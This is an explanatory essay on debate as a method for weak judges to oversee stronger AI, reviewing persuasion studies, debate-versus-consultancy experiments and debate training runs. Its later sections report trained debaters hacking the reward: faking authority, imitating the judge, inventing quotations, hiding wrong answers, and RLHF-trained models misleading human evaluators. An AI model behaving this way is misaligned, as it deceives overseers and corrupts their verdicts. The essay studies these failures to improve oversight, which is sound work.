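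Suppose a rating is the sum of a sentence's real quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero. If quality and error vary equally, a sentence rated 3 has an average quality of 1.5. If the variance of the error is ten times as large, a sentence rated 11 has an average quality of only 1. It is still better than a typical sentence, but most of its rating is error. This gets worse if errors are much larger for some kinds of sentence than for others, because searching harder for high ratings is more likely to find those kinds. Yudkowsky compares this with early search engines that ranked pages by keywords. Pages that mentioned omelettes often contained omelette recipes, until spammers learned to fill their pages with the word.

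Ngo largely accepted this argument and saw it as a reason to value debate, which might let people reliably evaluate more complex arguments. Ngo expected debate to fail eventually too, but hoped it would first help researchers find a method that scales further. Ngo didn't have strong intuitions about whether that hope was justified. Another commenter suggested having people judge individual steps of an argument, as in a mathematical proof, where a harder theorem needs more steps but not necessarily harder ones.

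Yudkowsky's imagined AI has no opponent, whereas in a debate a second AI searches just as hard and gains by exposing whatever the first one exploits. This protects the judge only if the judge can recognise the problem once warned. People can recognise a page stuffed with the word "omelette" when someone shows it to them, but they may not be able to recognise a weakness in their own judgement. In that case, the opponent would do better to exploit the same weakness than to explain it.

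Yudkowsky and Irving argued about scalable oversight in person for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying that aligning superhuman AI is beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. His disagreement can hardly rest on confidence in debate as it stands, because he told 80,000 Hours that none of the oversight methods people are applying definitely works at scale. He hopes that theory and small experiments can identify which methods would keep working beyond human ability.

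### When manipulation pays better than argument

How much these failures matter depends on what else a debater could do with its effort. In a simple model with invented numbers, each side divides 10 units of effort between argument and manipulation. A unit of argument moves the judge's log-odds by 0.3 towards the side making it if that side is defending the true answer, but by only 0.1 if it is defending the false one, because false answers are harder to defend. A unit of manipulation moves the log-odds by *w* towards whichever side uses it. The judge starts out 50% confident in each side, and the probability that it picks a side equals its final confidence in that side.

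Each side puts all its effort into whatever gains it more. If *w* is 0.05, both argue. The true side gains 3 and the false side gains 1, so the true side's log-odds of winning are 2, and it wins 88% of the time.

| Value of a unit of manipulation | True side | False side | Log-odds for the truth | True side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Argues, gains 3 | Argues, gains 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.2 | Argues, gains 3 | Manipulates, gains 2 | 1 | 73% |
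| 0.5 | Manipulates, gains 5 | Manipulates, gains 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 for the true side, 0.6 for the false side | Manipulates, gains 5 | Manipulates, gains 6 | −1 | 27% |

The true side's advantage starts to shrink when *w* passes 0.1, because the false side switches to manipulation. The advantage disappears at 0.3, where manipulation becomes as effective as honest argument even for the true side. Beyond that point, both sides manipulate and the verdict does not depend on the question. The last row adds a judge whose weaknesses favour the false side, as belief bias might.

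The figures also depend on how the judge turns confidence into a verdict. A judge who always picked the likelier side would be right every time in the first two rows, guess at random in the third and be wrong every time in the last. Small changes in the value of manipulation could then take the judge from always right to always wrong.

In self-play, the average reward is one half in every row because the same model plays both sides and their rewards add up to one. In the first row, the true side averages 0.88 and the false side 0.12, while in the last they average 0.27 and 0.73. A developer who watched only the average reward couldn't tell whether the model had learned to argue well or to manipulate. Testing the model against its earlier versions wouldn't show which it had learned either, because both skills help it beat them.

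A high win rate for the truth also doesn't show that the model has learned to value good arguments. The debaters in the first row argue only because argument wins more often than manipulation. If they found a better way to manipulate the judge, they would use it.

Exposing manipulation can lead debaters to argue instead. Suppose *w* is 0.5, but the opponent points out each manipulation and the judge then takes 0.45 off what it gained. A unit of manipulation is now worth 0.05, less than a unit of argument for either side, so both go back to arguing and the true side again wins 88% of the time. A penalty of 0.3 would leave manipulation worth 0.2 and raise the true side's share of wins to only 73%, and a penalty of 0.2 or less would have no effect. With the biased judge in the last row, a penalty of 0.45 leaves manipulation worth 0.15 to the false side, which keeps manipulating, but the true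 side goes back to arguing and wins 82% of the time.

The calculation assumes that a side loses nothing by exposing its opponent's manipulation, and that the judge can tell a justified accusation from a false one. If the judge believed every accusation, honest arguments would also lose 0.45 per unit. Each unit of argument would then count against the side that made it, manipulation would again be the better choice for both sides, and the true side would again win half the time.

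## Whether judges get closer to the truth as debaters become more persuasive

That calculation used invented values for argument and manipulation, and no experiment has measured either one. But experimenters can measure how often judges reach the right answer and whether this changes as debaters become more persuasive.

### Persuasion without an opponent

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paired online participants with an AI model or a human persuader for a text conversation about a British policy proposal. Participants rated their agreement with the proposal from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic,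 and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. Coaching 43 of the debaters with the AI that had out-persuaded them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. Participants were about as likely to think their partner had made things up whether a small or large share of the partner's claims was inaccurate.

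When Hackenburg and colleagues asked again five to ten months later, most of the effect had faded. This does little to reduce the concern for debate, where the judge rules immediately and the reward depends on that ruling.

Policy proposals have no correct answer, so the change in opinion doesn't show whether people moved towards the truth. An earlier study comes closer to showing this because it checked the accuracy of what the models told people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, had 19 models argue with 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues. Of the eight persuasion strategies they tried, telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But it also made some of the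 most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others.

Selecting for persuasion had a similar effect. The researchers trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and sent the one it predicted would be most persuasive. For the open models they tested, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

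The false claims seem to be more a by-product of making many claims at once than the source of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Rewarding persuasion can therefore make a model less truthful even if false claims persuade no better than true ones, as long as nobody checks the claims. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to check them.

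### Debates about a hidden story

In the first experiments with an opponent, short exchanges of arguments didn't make people more accurate. Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported this in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) and in a two-turn follow-up.

Judges did better with longer debates. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges saw only quoted passages of a science-fiction story and could continue a debate for as many rounds as they liked, though this slightly lowered their score. They picked the right answer in 84% of debates between people and in 74% of consultancies, where one person argued without an opponent. When GPT-4 argued instead, the figures were 78% and 80%, so having an opponent made no measurable difference.

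Having an opponent probably made little difference with GPT-4 because it was bad at deceiving the judge. When arguing for the wrong answer as a consultant, it fooled the judge only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants. Judges were more accurate with skilled people than with GPT-4 in debate, but less accurate in consultancy. Michael and colleagues see this as a sign that debate will become more useful as AI improves, although only the difference between debate and consultancy with human participants was statistically significant.

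*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* varied how persuasive the debaters were to test whether this brought judges closer to the truth. The experimenters generated up to 16 versions of each argument and had a model that hadn't read the story pick the one most likely to win. They also had some models criticise and revise their own arguments. This gave them 20 debaters of different strengths.

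| Judge | Without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

As debaters became more persuasive, the AI judge became more accurate. As consultants became more persuasive, it became less accurate.

General skill at persuasion can't explain the rise in judges' accuracy, because in self-play both debaters have it. Accuracy depends on the gap between how well a model argues for right answers and how well it argues for wrong ones. Khan and colleagues gave each debater separate Elo ratings for the two tasks. If a model's rating is 100 points higher when it defends the right answer, that answer wins 64% of the time, and adding 200 points to both ratings wouldn't change that. Accuracy rises to 76% only if the gap widens to 200 points. The gap did widen in these debates as the models became more persuasive, but among consultants, those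 arguing for wrong answers gained more from the same kind of selection.

Picking the most persuasive of a dozen or so candidate responses lowered the accuracy of claims in political conversations and the judge's accuracy in consultancy, but raised the judge's accuracy in debate. The obvious difference between consultancy and debate is the opponent. But in both, a program compared every quotation with the story and marked the genuine ones, and the experimenters told judges to trust only those. A debater with the right answer could often prove it by quoting a sentence, and a liar couldn't pass off an invented quotation as genuine. Without this tool, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, a debater could make up a different story that fitted the wrong answer, and the judge would have no way of knowing.

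The results therefore apply best to questions that short, checkable evidence can settle, such as what a contract allows or what a log file records. They apply poorly to questions where the evidence is spread over thousands of papers or consists of a model's own sense of what tends to work. Judges who can't see the story also start with almost nothing, so any debate can help them a lot. Some of their improvement comes from debaters finding the relevant passage for them, not from getting better at weighing arguments.

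We also don't know how the results would hold up against better liars. In both studies, the debater with the right answer often lost by overlooking good evidence. Michael and colleagues found this in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong. Stronger debaters should make that mistake less often, but Michael and colleagues warn that the dishonest side may have a winning strategy that their debaters never found. Choosing the best of 16 arguments also puts only mild pressure on debaters compared with training. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael (2024) trained models in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. On the same kind of reading task, AI judges became more accurate when debaters had trained to win, but not when consultants had trained to persuade.

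In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested weak judges on mathematics, coding and logic as well as reading comprehension. On the mathematics, coding and logic questions, where no text was hidden from the judge, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy than it did on reading comprehension, and was often little better than letting the judge answer alone.

### Judges who already have an opinion

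In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong views, unlike a science-fiction story they haven't read. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim using reference sources, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false, and judges could question them. The table shows judges' accuracy before and after debate and consultancy.

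| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate improved accuracy by 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptics. These figures are the differences between final scores in debate and in consultancy, and the one for sceptics isn't statistically significant. Both groups gained about seven points from debate, and the figure for mainstream judges is larger mostly because consultancy made them less accurate.

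When a consultant argued against the right answer, only 39.5% of the mainstream judges who had started with that answer still had it at the end, compared with 60.9% of the sceptics. Mainstream judges were much less likely to be misled when they heard from two opposing debaters, going from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

Debate also made judges' confidence more informative than consultancy did, where judges heard a single adviser. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, better than the judges did after consultancy.

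This is encouraging evidence about prior beliefs, but it isn't a severe test. The sceptics began with the right answer on 62% of the claims, almost as many as the mainstream judges, so most debates didn't require them to give up a strongly held belief. The debaters could also cite scientific papers, which has some of the same advantages as quoting from a hidden story.

The researchers then replaced the human judges with GPT-4o. As an ordinary judge, it was correct in 69.8% of debates, about the same as people. It was correct in 78.5% when it had a persona modelled on one of the human judges and the debaters knew that persona. Rahman and colleagues think such judges might help supervise stronger models, but here GPT-4o was judging copies of itself.

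### When a critic helps

All these experiments assigned the debaters their sides, so they measure how judges decide but not which side a debater would choose. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) let the models choose. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy, the critic, decided whether it agreed with the solution. After both had argued their positions, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem and solution. Hidden tests or an answer key supplied the ground truth. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

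Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. Ordinary accuracy can be high even if a judge approves every solution. If 70 out of 100 solutions are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%, because it never catches a wrong one.

Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings. The table's last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution for itself, according to a review of transcripts.

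| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 to +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

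(The range in the top row reflects two different prompts for the judge. The changes in the bottom two rows are within the range of chance.)

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony. The three successful pairings met both conditions and the other two met neither. In all five, the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone wasn't enough.

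The data can't show whether both conditions are needed, because there are only five pairings and the two conditions always hold or fail together. A judge might also stop checking because the critic has nothing useful to add. But the weaker judges, in the bottom two rows, checked less once they had a critic to listen to. This is a danger for debate because a critic trained to win could exploit that habit, though these critics had no such training.

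Where debate helped, it did so mainly by reducing the share of wrong solutions that judges approved, by between 7 and 10 percentage points. Judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. For training, approving fewer wrong solutions is more useful than rejecting fewer correct ones, because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for it. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant did not close the gap to debate, so the benefit there didn't come simply from giving the judge more to read.

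Almost all of it came from the critic's opening statement. On the successful pairings, judges who read only the openings gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases as judges who read the full debate. This doesn't fit well with the original picture of debate, in which debaters use each reply to uncover something hidden in the last one. One explanation is that a programming bug is easy to confirm once someone points it out, so there is little left to argue about. Longer exchanges may matter more when the first objection is hard to assess.

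### People and AI models judging the same debates

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported an experiment testing human and AI judges on the same material, without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, about ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. They chose judges so that roughly half began with a mistaken general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each human judge picked the statement they thought was true, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with three turns of at most 100 words each, and picked again.

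The share of judges with the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (from 38 to 53 of 92 judges) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy (from 41 to 39 of 80). The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the comparison with consultancy is less clear because the two groups started almost ten points apart. With groups this small, the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be chance.

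Because accuracy started at only 41.3%, it would have risen to about 50% even if reading a debate had merely confused everyone into guessing. Guessing would produce a result at least as far from half as the observed 53 out of 92 about one time in six. However, another 127 people read the same kind of debate before a group discussion, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%. Together, the two groups make it unlikely that judges were only guessing. The evidence is weaker for Carro and colleagues' suggestion that the benefit carries over to related questions. Judges who read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about another were right 58.4% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than chance.

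Judges' confidence again helped predict whether they were right. Judges who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time, but 75% of the time when they put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 28% of judgments were that confident, so a developer who kept only those would discard most of the data.

AI judges gave mixed results. The table shows six of them without any instructions about what to believe.

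| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a very small model, are statistically significant. Most of these judges could already answer correctly, probably from their training data, so a debate could add little and a persuasive case for the false statement could mislead them. Gemma's accuracy fell from well above chance to slightly below it, apparently because it read a much stronger model's arguments for both sides.

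To make the AI judges more like the human ones, Carro and colleagues also told some of them to hold a mistaken general belief. After debate, the share of correct answers from misinformed copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, but for GPT-5.2 it fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt asked the models both to answer from an assigned point of view and to change it if they heard strong enough reasons, so a model that kept its view may just have been following the first instruction.

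The results only partly fit the idea that debate helps when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, but not when it is much weaker or nearly as good. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues saw signs of this pattern in 2024. Gemma, as a much weaker judge, and Claude Sonnet 4, as a nearly equal one, both fit it. The human judges don't, because they presumably knew far less about these subjects than Claude Opus 4.5 and still improved. Differences in knowledge and in the ability to follow an argument probably have different effects, and this experiment varied both at once.

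### Groups of judges

If individual judges make different mistakes, a vote should cancel some of them out. Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges after the fact and weighted their votes by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result for people in the study. A simple majority vote reached 62.5%. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussions and 62.2% after them. When the panel included two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% before discussion to 57.1% after it, which may be chance.

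Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel, gave some of them a true general belief and the rest a false one, and had them discuss each debate. When the panel had to reach a consensus, its accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The drop came from panels where two of the three members had started with the true belief. Their accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%, because the misinformed member sometimes persuaded the other two.

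When panels didn't have to agree, outnumbered judges often gave in to the majority. Those with the right answer did so 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for those with the wrong one. The judges were now persuading each other, and being right gave them no advantage. Another possible explanation, from Carro and colleagues, is that the misinformed copies held their assigned belief more firmly.

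Panels of different models did better. In seven-member panels, outnumbered judges gave in to the majority 11.1% of the time when they were right and 27.8% when they were wrong. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Enlarging a panel from three members to seven made no reliable difference, as one would expect if copies of the same model share the same mistakes. But the mixed panels also gave each judge a different demographic persona, so the improvement could have come from the personas rather than the variety of models. The experiment also did not test whether mixed panels would do even better by voting without discussion, as the human judges did.

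## What debaters learn when they are trained on the judge's verdict

Most of the debaters in those experiments were people or ready-made models that never learned from the verdicts. Training on the verdicts makes the judge's task much harder. A judge may decide 80% of debates correctly at first, but over thousands of debates, training adjusts the debating model towards whatever that judge has rewarded. The judge's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy after training.

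### How a gap opens between reward and correctness

A common training procedure turns verdicts into changes in the model as follows.

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem.
2. In a debate, a critic responds to each solution. Training without an opponent skips this step.
3. The judge votes on each solution several times, and the share of favourable votes is the reward.
4. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for that problem. It makes solutions that scored above average more likely and the others less likely.
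5. The slightly altered model moves on to the next problem, but the judge stays the same.

Suppose the model writes four solutions, two of them correct, and the judge votes eight times on each. The numbers are invented.

| Solution | Votes | Reward | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 | 0.75 | +0.09 |
| Correct | 6 | 0.75 | +0.09 |
| Wrong and hesitant | 2 | 0.25 | −0.41 |
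| Wrong and confident | 7 | 0.875 | +0.22 |

The majority vote is right about three of the four solutions, but the confident wrong one gets the largest boost. If the model then writes more solutions like it, the average reward will rise while the share of correct answers falls. A critic, Bob, can prevent this by pointing out the mistake in the confident solution. If its votes drop from seven to two, the average reward falls to 0.5, so both correct solutions are 0.25 above the average and both wrong ones are 0.25 below it.

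Since the reward can rise for good or bad reasons, researchers also need to compare the verdicts with the ground truth. Kenton and colleagues do this in their 2026 training experiment with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It uses four counts: correct solutions the judge accepts (true positives, TP) or rejects (false negatives, FN), and wrong solutions the judge accepts (false positives, FP) or rejects (true negatives, TN).

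MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The MCC is 1 if the judge is always right, −1 if it is always wrong, and close to 0 if its verdicts are unrelated to correctness. The next table gives three invented sets of verdicts on 100 solutions, of which 60 are correct.

| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Alice wins | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54 | 6 | 8 | 32 | 62% | 0.71 |
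| Alice has learned to fool the judge | 58 | 2 | 24 | 16 | 82% | 0.47 |
| Bob has learned to fool the judge | 30 | 30 | 2 | 38 | 32% | 0.47 |

In the first row, the top of the fraction is 54 × 32 − 8 × 6 = 1,680 and the bottom is about 2,378, which gives 0.71. Alice solves 60 problems in all three rows, but going by reward alone, she seems to have improved in the second and got worse in the third. The MCC falls by the same amount in both, so it detects exploitation by either side.

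Kenton and colleagues count any fall in the MCC during training as reward hacking. This is a little too broad, because the MCC can also fall when Alice stops making obvious mistakes and only subtle ones are left for the judge to catch. A fall in the MCC is stronger evidence of hacking when Alice's accuracy falls too.

### Training without an opponent

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) tested whether training for approval makes wrong answers more convincing. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards: correctness, the approval of a person with limited time, and an automatic score that stands in for that person. Developers want correct outputs but can usually measure only approval, and asking people at every training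 step is too expensive, so they train on the automatic score. A model may learn to exploit that score without fooling people, or it may learn tricks that fool people too.

Researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the reading task, they tried two automatic scores, one based on human evaluations of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. A program scored 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. People then checked outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

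| Task and training score | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific score | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general score | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness hardly changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed between the two answers. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, so they weren't getting careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

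In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on the ICLR Blogposts site, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reported serious problems in the reading experiments. The training code cut passages to about a tenth of their average length. By GPT-4o's assessment, this removed the information needed to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The automatic scores also didn't take the passage into account. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they used the newer model with the shortened passages, although accuracy then stayed near chance.

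The critics re-ran only one of the three settings and none of the human evaluations. The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the task descriptions cut short. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a fuller version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that cutting texts is common in this kind of training and that they withheld the passage to imitate evaluators who have no time to check a long document.

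Even if that reply is right, the reading results apply only to training in which the scorer can't check the facts and so can reward an argument only for how it sounds. This training produced arguments that misled people who, unlike the scorer, had the passage in front of them. The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen with a scorer that could check the facts.

### Adding a critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported on training debaters with a judge that could see the whole problem but was weaker than they were. The debaters were copies of a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. The problems, split evenly between training and testing, resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve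 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The debater model started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge, as a new generation of AI might overtake the older one supervising it.

One model played both roles, and in each it reasoned privately before writing a text for the judge. Bob's critique was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and he lost reward for exceeding the limit.

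| Training | Basis of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | Judge's votes on her solution | 72.6% |
| Alice and Bob | Judge's votes after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Alice alone, with an answer key | Whether her final answer is correct | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on verdicts and training on correct answers. The gain was only 2.1 percentage points, measured over three runs without Bob and four with him. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate reaches the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

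The larger difference came after the peak. Alice's reward kept rising without Bob while her accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. With Bob, her accuracy levelled off near its peak and the MCC held steady for much longer. Developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop, so they would probably train past the 72.6% peak and end up with a worse model. Adding Bob slowed training, because half of the practice went to him and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable.

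When Alice was trained alone, she learned to sound authoritative, take unjustified shortcuts, declare problems flawed, and add text imitating the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such imitations when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One of the problems shows how the judge went wrong. During the day, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile in order, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch the secretary has typed the eighth. In how many different orders could the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? Alice answered 128 because she assumed the ninth letter always comes first after lunch. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed the ninth letter before lunch or may receive it partway through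 the afternoon. The judge repeated Alice's reasoning, including the assumption, and accepted her answer.

In a debate from a similar stage of training, Alice based her answer on a value that no permitted numbers could produce. Bob explained this within his 100 words, and the judge ruled against her. Alice still took shortcuts when she trained with Bob, but she no longer imitated the other participants.

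Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly why the critic helped, but a further experiment suggests one reason. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model with the answer key did much better on problems it had practised than on new ones. Training on verdicts produced a smaller gap in reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, whereas different problems need different mathematics. A model could then learn a trick from a few problems and use it on all the others. A critic may make such tricks less effective by directing the judge to the details of each solution.

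They also looked for the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared, in which debaters forget how to expose lies and have to relearn it. They matched Alice from one point in training against Bob from slightly earlier or later. Alice improved for about the first 40% of training and Bob for about the first 25%. After those points, neither improved consistently, and no clear cycles appeared. The two may have reached an equilibrium, or the algorithm may have stopped finding better strategies.

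### A weaker judge and an extra turn

To weaken the judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and kept its written response under 50 words, so it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. Alice learned to exploit this judge faster than the standard one. Adding Bob's critique slowed the judge's decline, and letting Alice reply to the critique slowed it further. With both, training with the weak judge led to nearly the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and a critique alone. Alice's reply made no difference with the standard judge.

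This supports the original idea that more debate can make up for a weaker judge. But the arguments were poor. Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotations and accusing Alice of misreading the problem, and Alice used her reply to accuse Bob in emphatic language. Still, the judge focused more on the mathematics after hearing her reply. Alice's first solutions, which the training is meant to improve, also got better.

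### When the reward contradicts the instructions

Training made Bob equally adversarial under both prompts, although one called him an "Honest Broker" and the other told him never to suggest that a solution was correct. Sometimes he pointed out steps that Alice had skipped. At other times he quibbled about the wording of the problem, for example asking whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

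Bob's quibbles rarely won a majority of the votes, but every vote he won added to his reward. If the reward had depended only on the majority, most of these quibbles would have received no reward. Averaging the votes makes the reward less noisy, but it also rewards arguments that don't win a majority.

Kenton and colleagues then told Alice to give a wrong final answer and hide the mistake from the judge. At first she did so, often clumsily, and sometimes revealed that she was supposed to be wrong. But as training went on, her accuracy rose to about the same peak as with the ordinary prompt, and her solutions became indistinguishable from ordinary ones. Kenton and colleagues think solving the problem was an easier way to win than disguising a mistake.

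Alice stopped following the dishonest instruction whether or not Bob was there, so the reward, not the critic, overrode it. Without Bob, however, she then began to exploit the judge, as she had with the ordinary prompt. The critic again slowed this later decline.

They also told Bob to mislead the judge by attacking Alice's correct solutions and defending her wrong ones, but tried this only with the weakened judge. Training didn't stop him from inventing errors, since he got more reward whenever the judge voted against her. The judge's verdicts got worse, but Alice reached about the same peak accuracy as before.

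In all these runs, the prompt influenced how a debater behaved at the start of training, and the reward largely determined how it behaved at the end. The reward made Alice abandon an instruction to be dishonest and Bob abandon an instruction to be honest. Alice earned more for correct answers only because the judge could usually recognise them, and Bob earned more whenever Alice lost votes, whether or not she deserved to, so neither reward favoured honesty for its own sake. Developers therefore can't rely on a prompt to keep a debater honest through training if the reward favours something else.

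The result with Alice is also weaker evidence than it may seem that debate can correct a deceptive model. Her prompt told her to solve the problem correctly in private before planning the mistake, so she usually only had to report the solution she had already worked out. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test and leave to future work the case of a model that learned to deceive in earlier training. Such a model might give correct answers while they were rewarded but keep its tendency to deceive.

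In their post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues argue that Bob's honesty mostly doesn't matter, because developers use only Alice's first answer once training is over. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty, and they would consider the method to be working even if Bob lied. This argument would be more convincing if Bob were a separate model. In their experiment, Alice and Bob shared the same parameters, so training Bob to bluff also changed Alice. That training had no obvious effect on Alice's accuracy, but they didn't test whether it made the model less honest elsewhere.

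### When the critic exploits the judge

The word limits were essential. In preliminary runs without them, Bob's critiques grew much longer, he won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The judge was mistaking longer critiques for stronger ones. People may make a similar mistake, since AI's advantage over expert human debaters also seemed to come from volume. Bob also had an advantage because he saw Alice's solution before attacking it, while she had to write one that would withstand any attack.

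Kenton and colleagues now think that a debater will learn to exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrain it. Limits of up to 150 words were enough in their experiment, though at 150 Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. But some subtle mistakes take more than 150 words to explain. The researchers could also check each limit against an answer key. On tasks without one, developers would have more trouble telling whether a limit was too loose or too tight.

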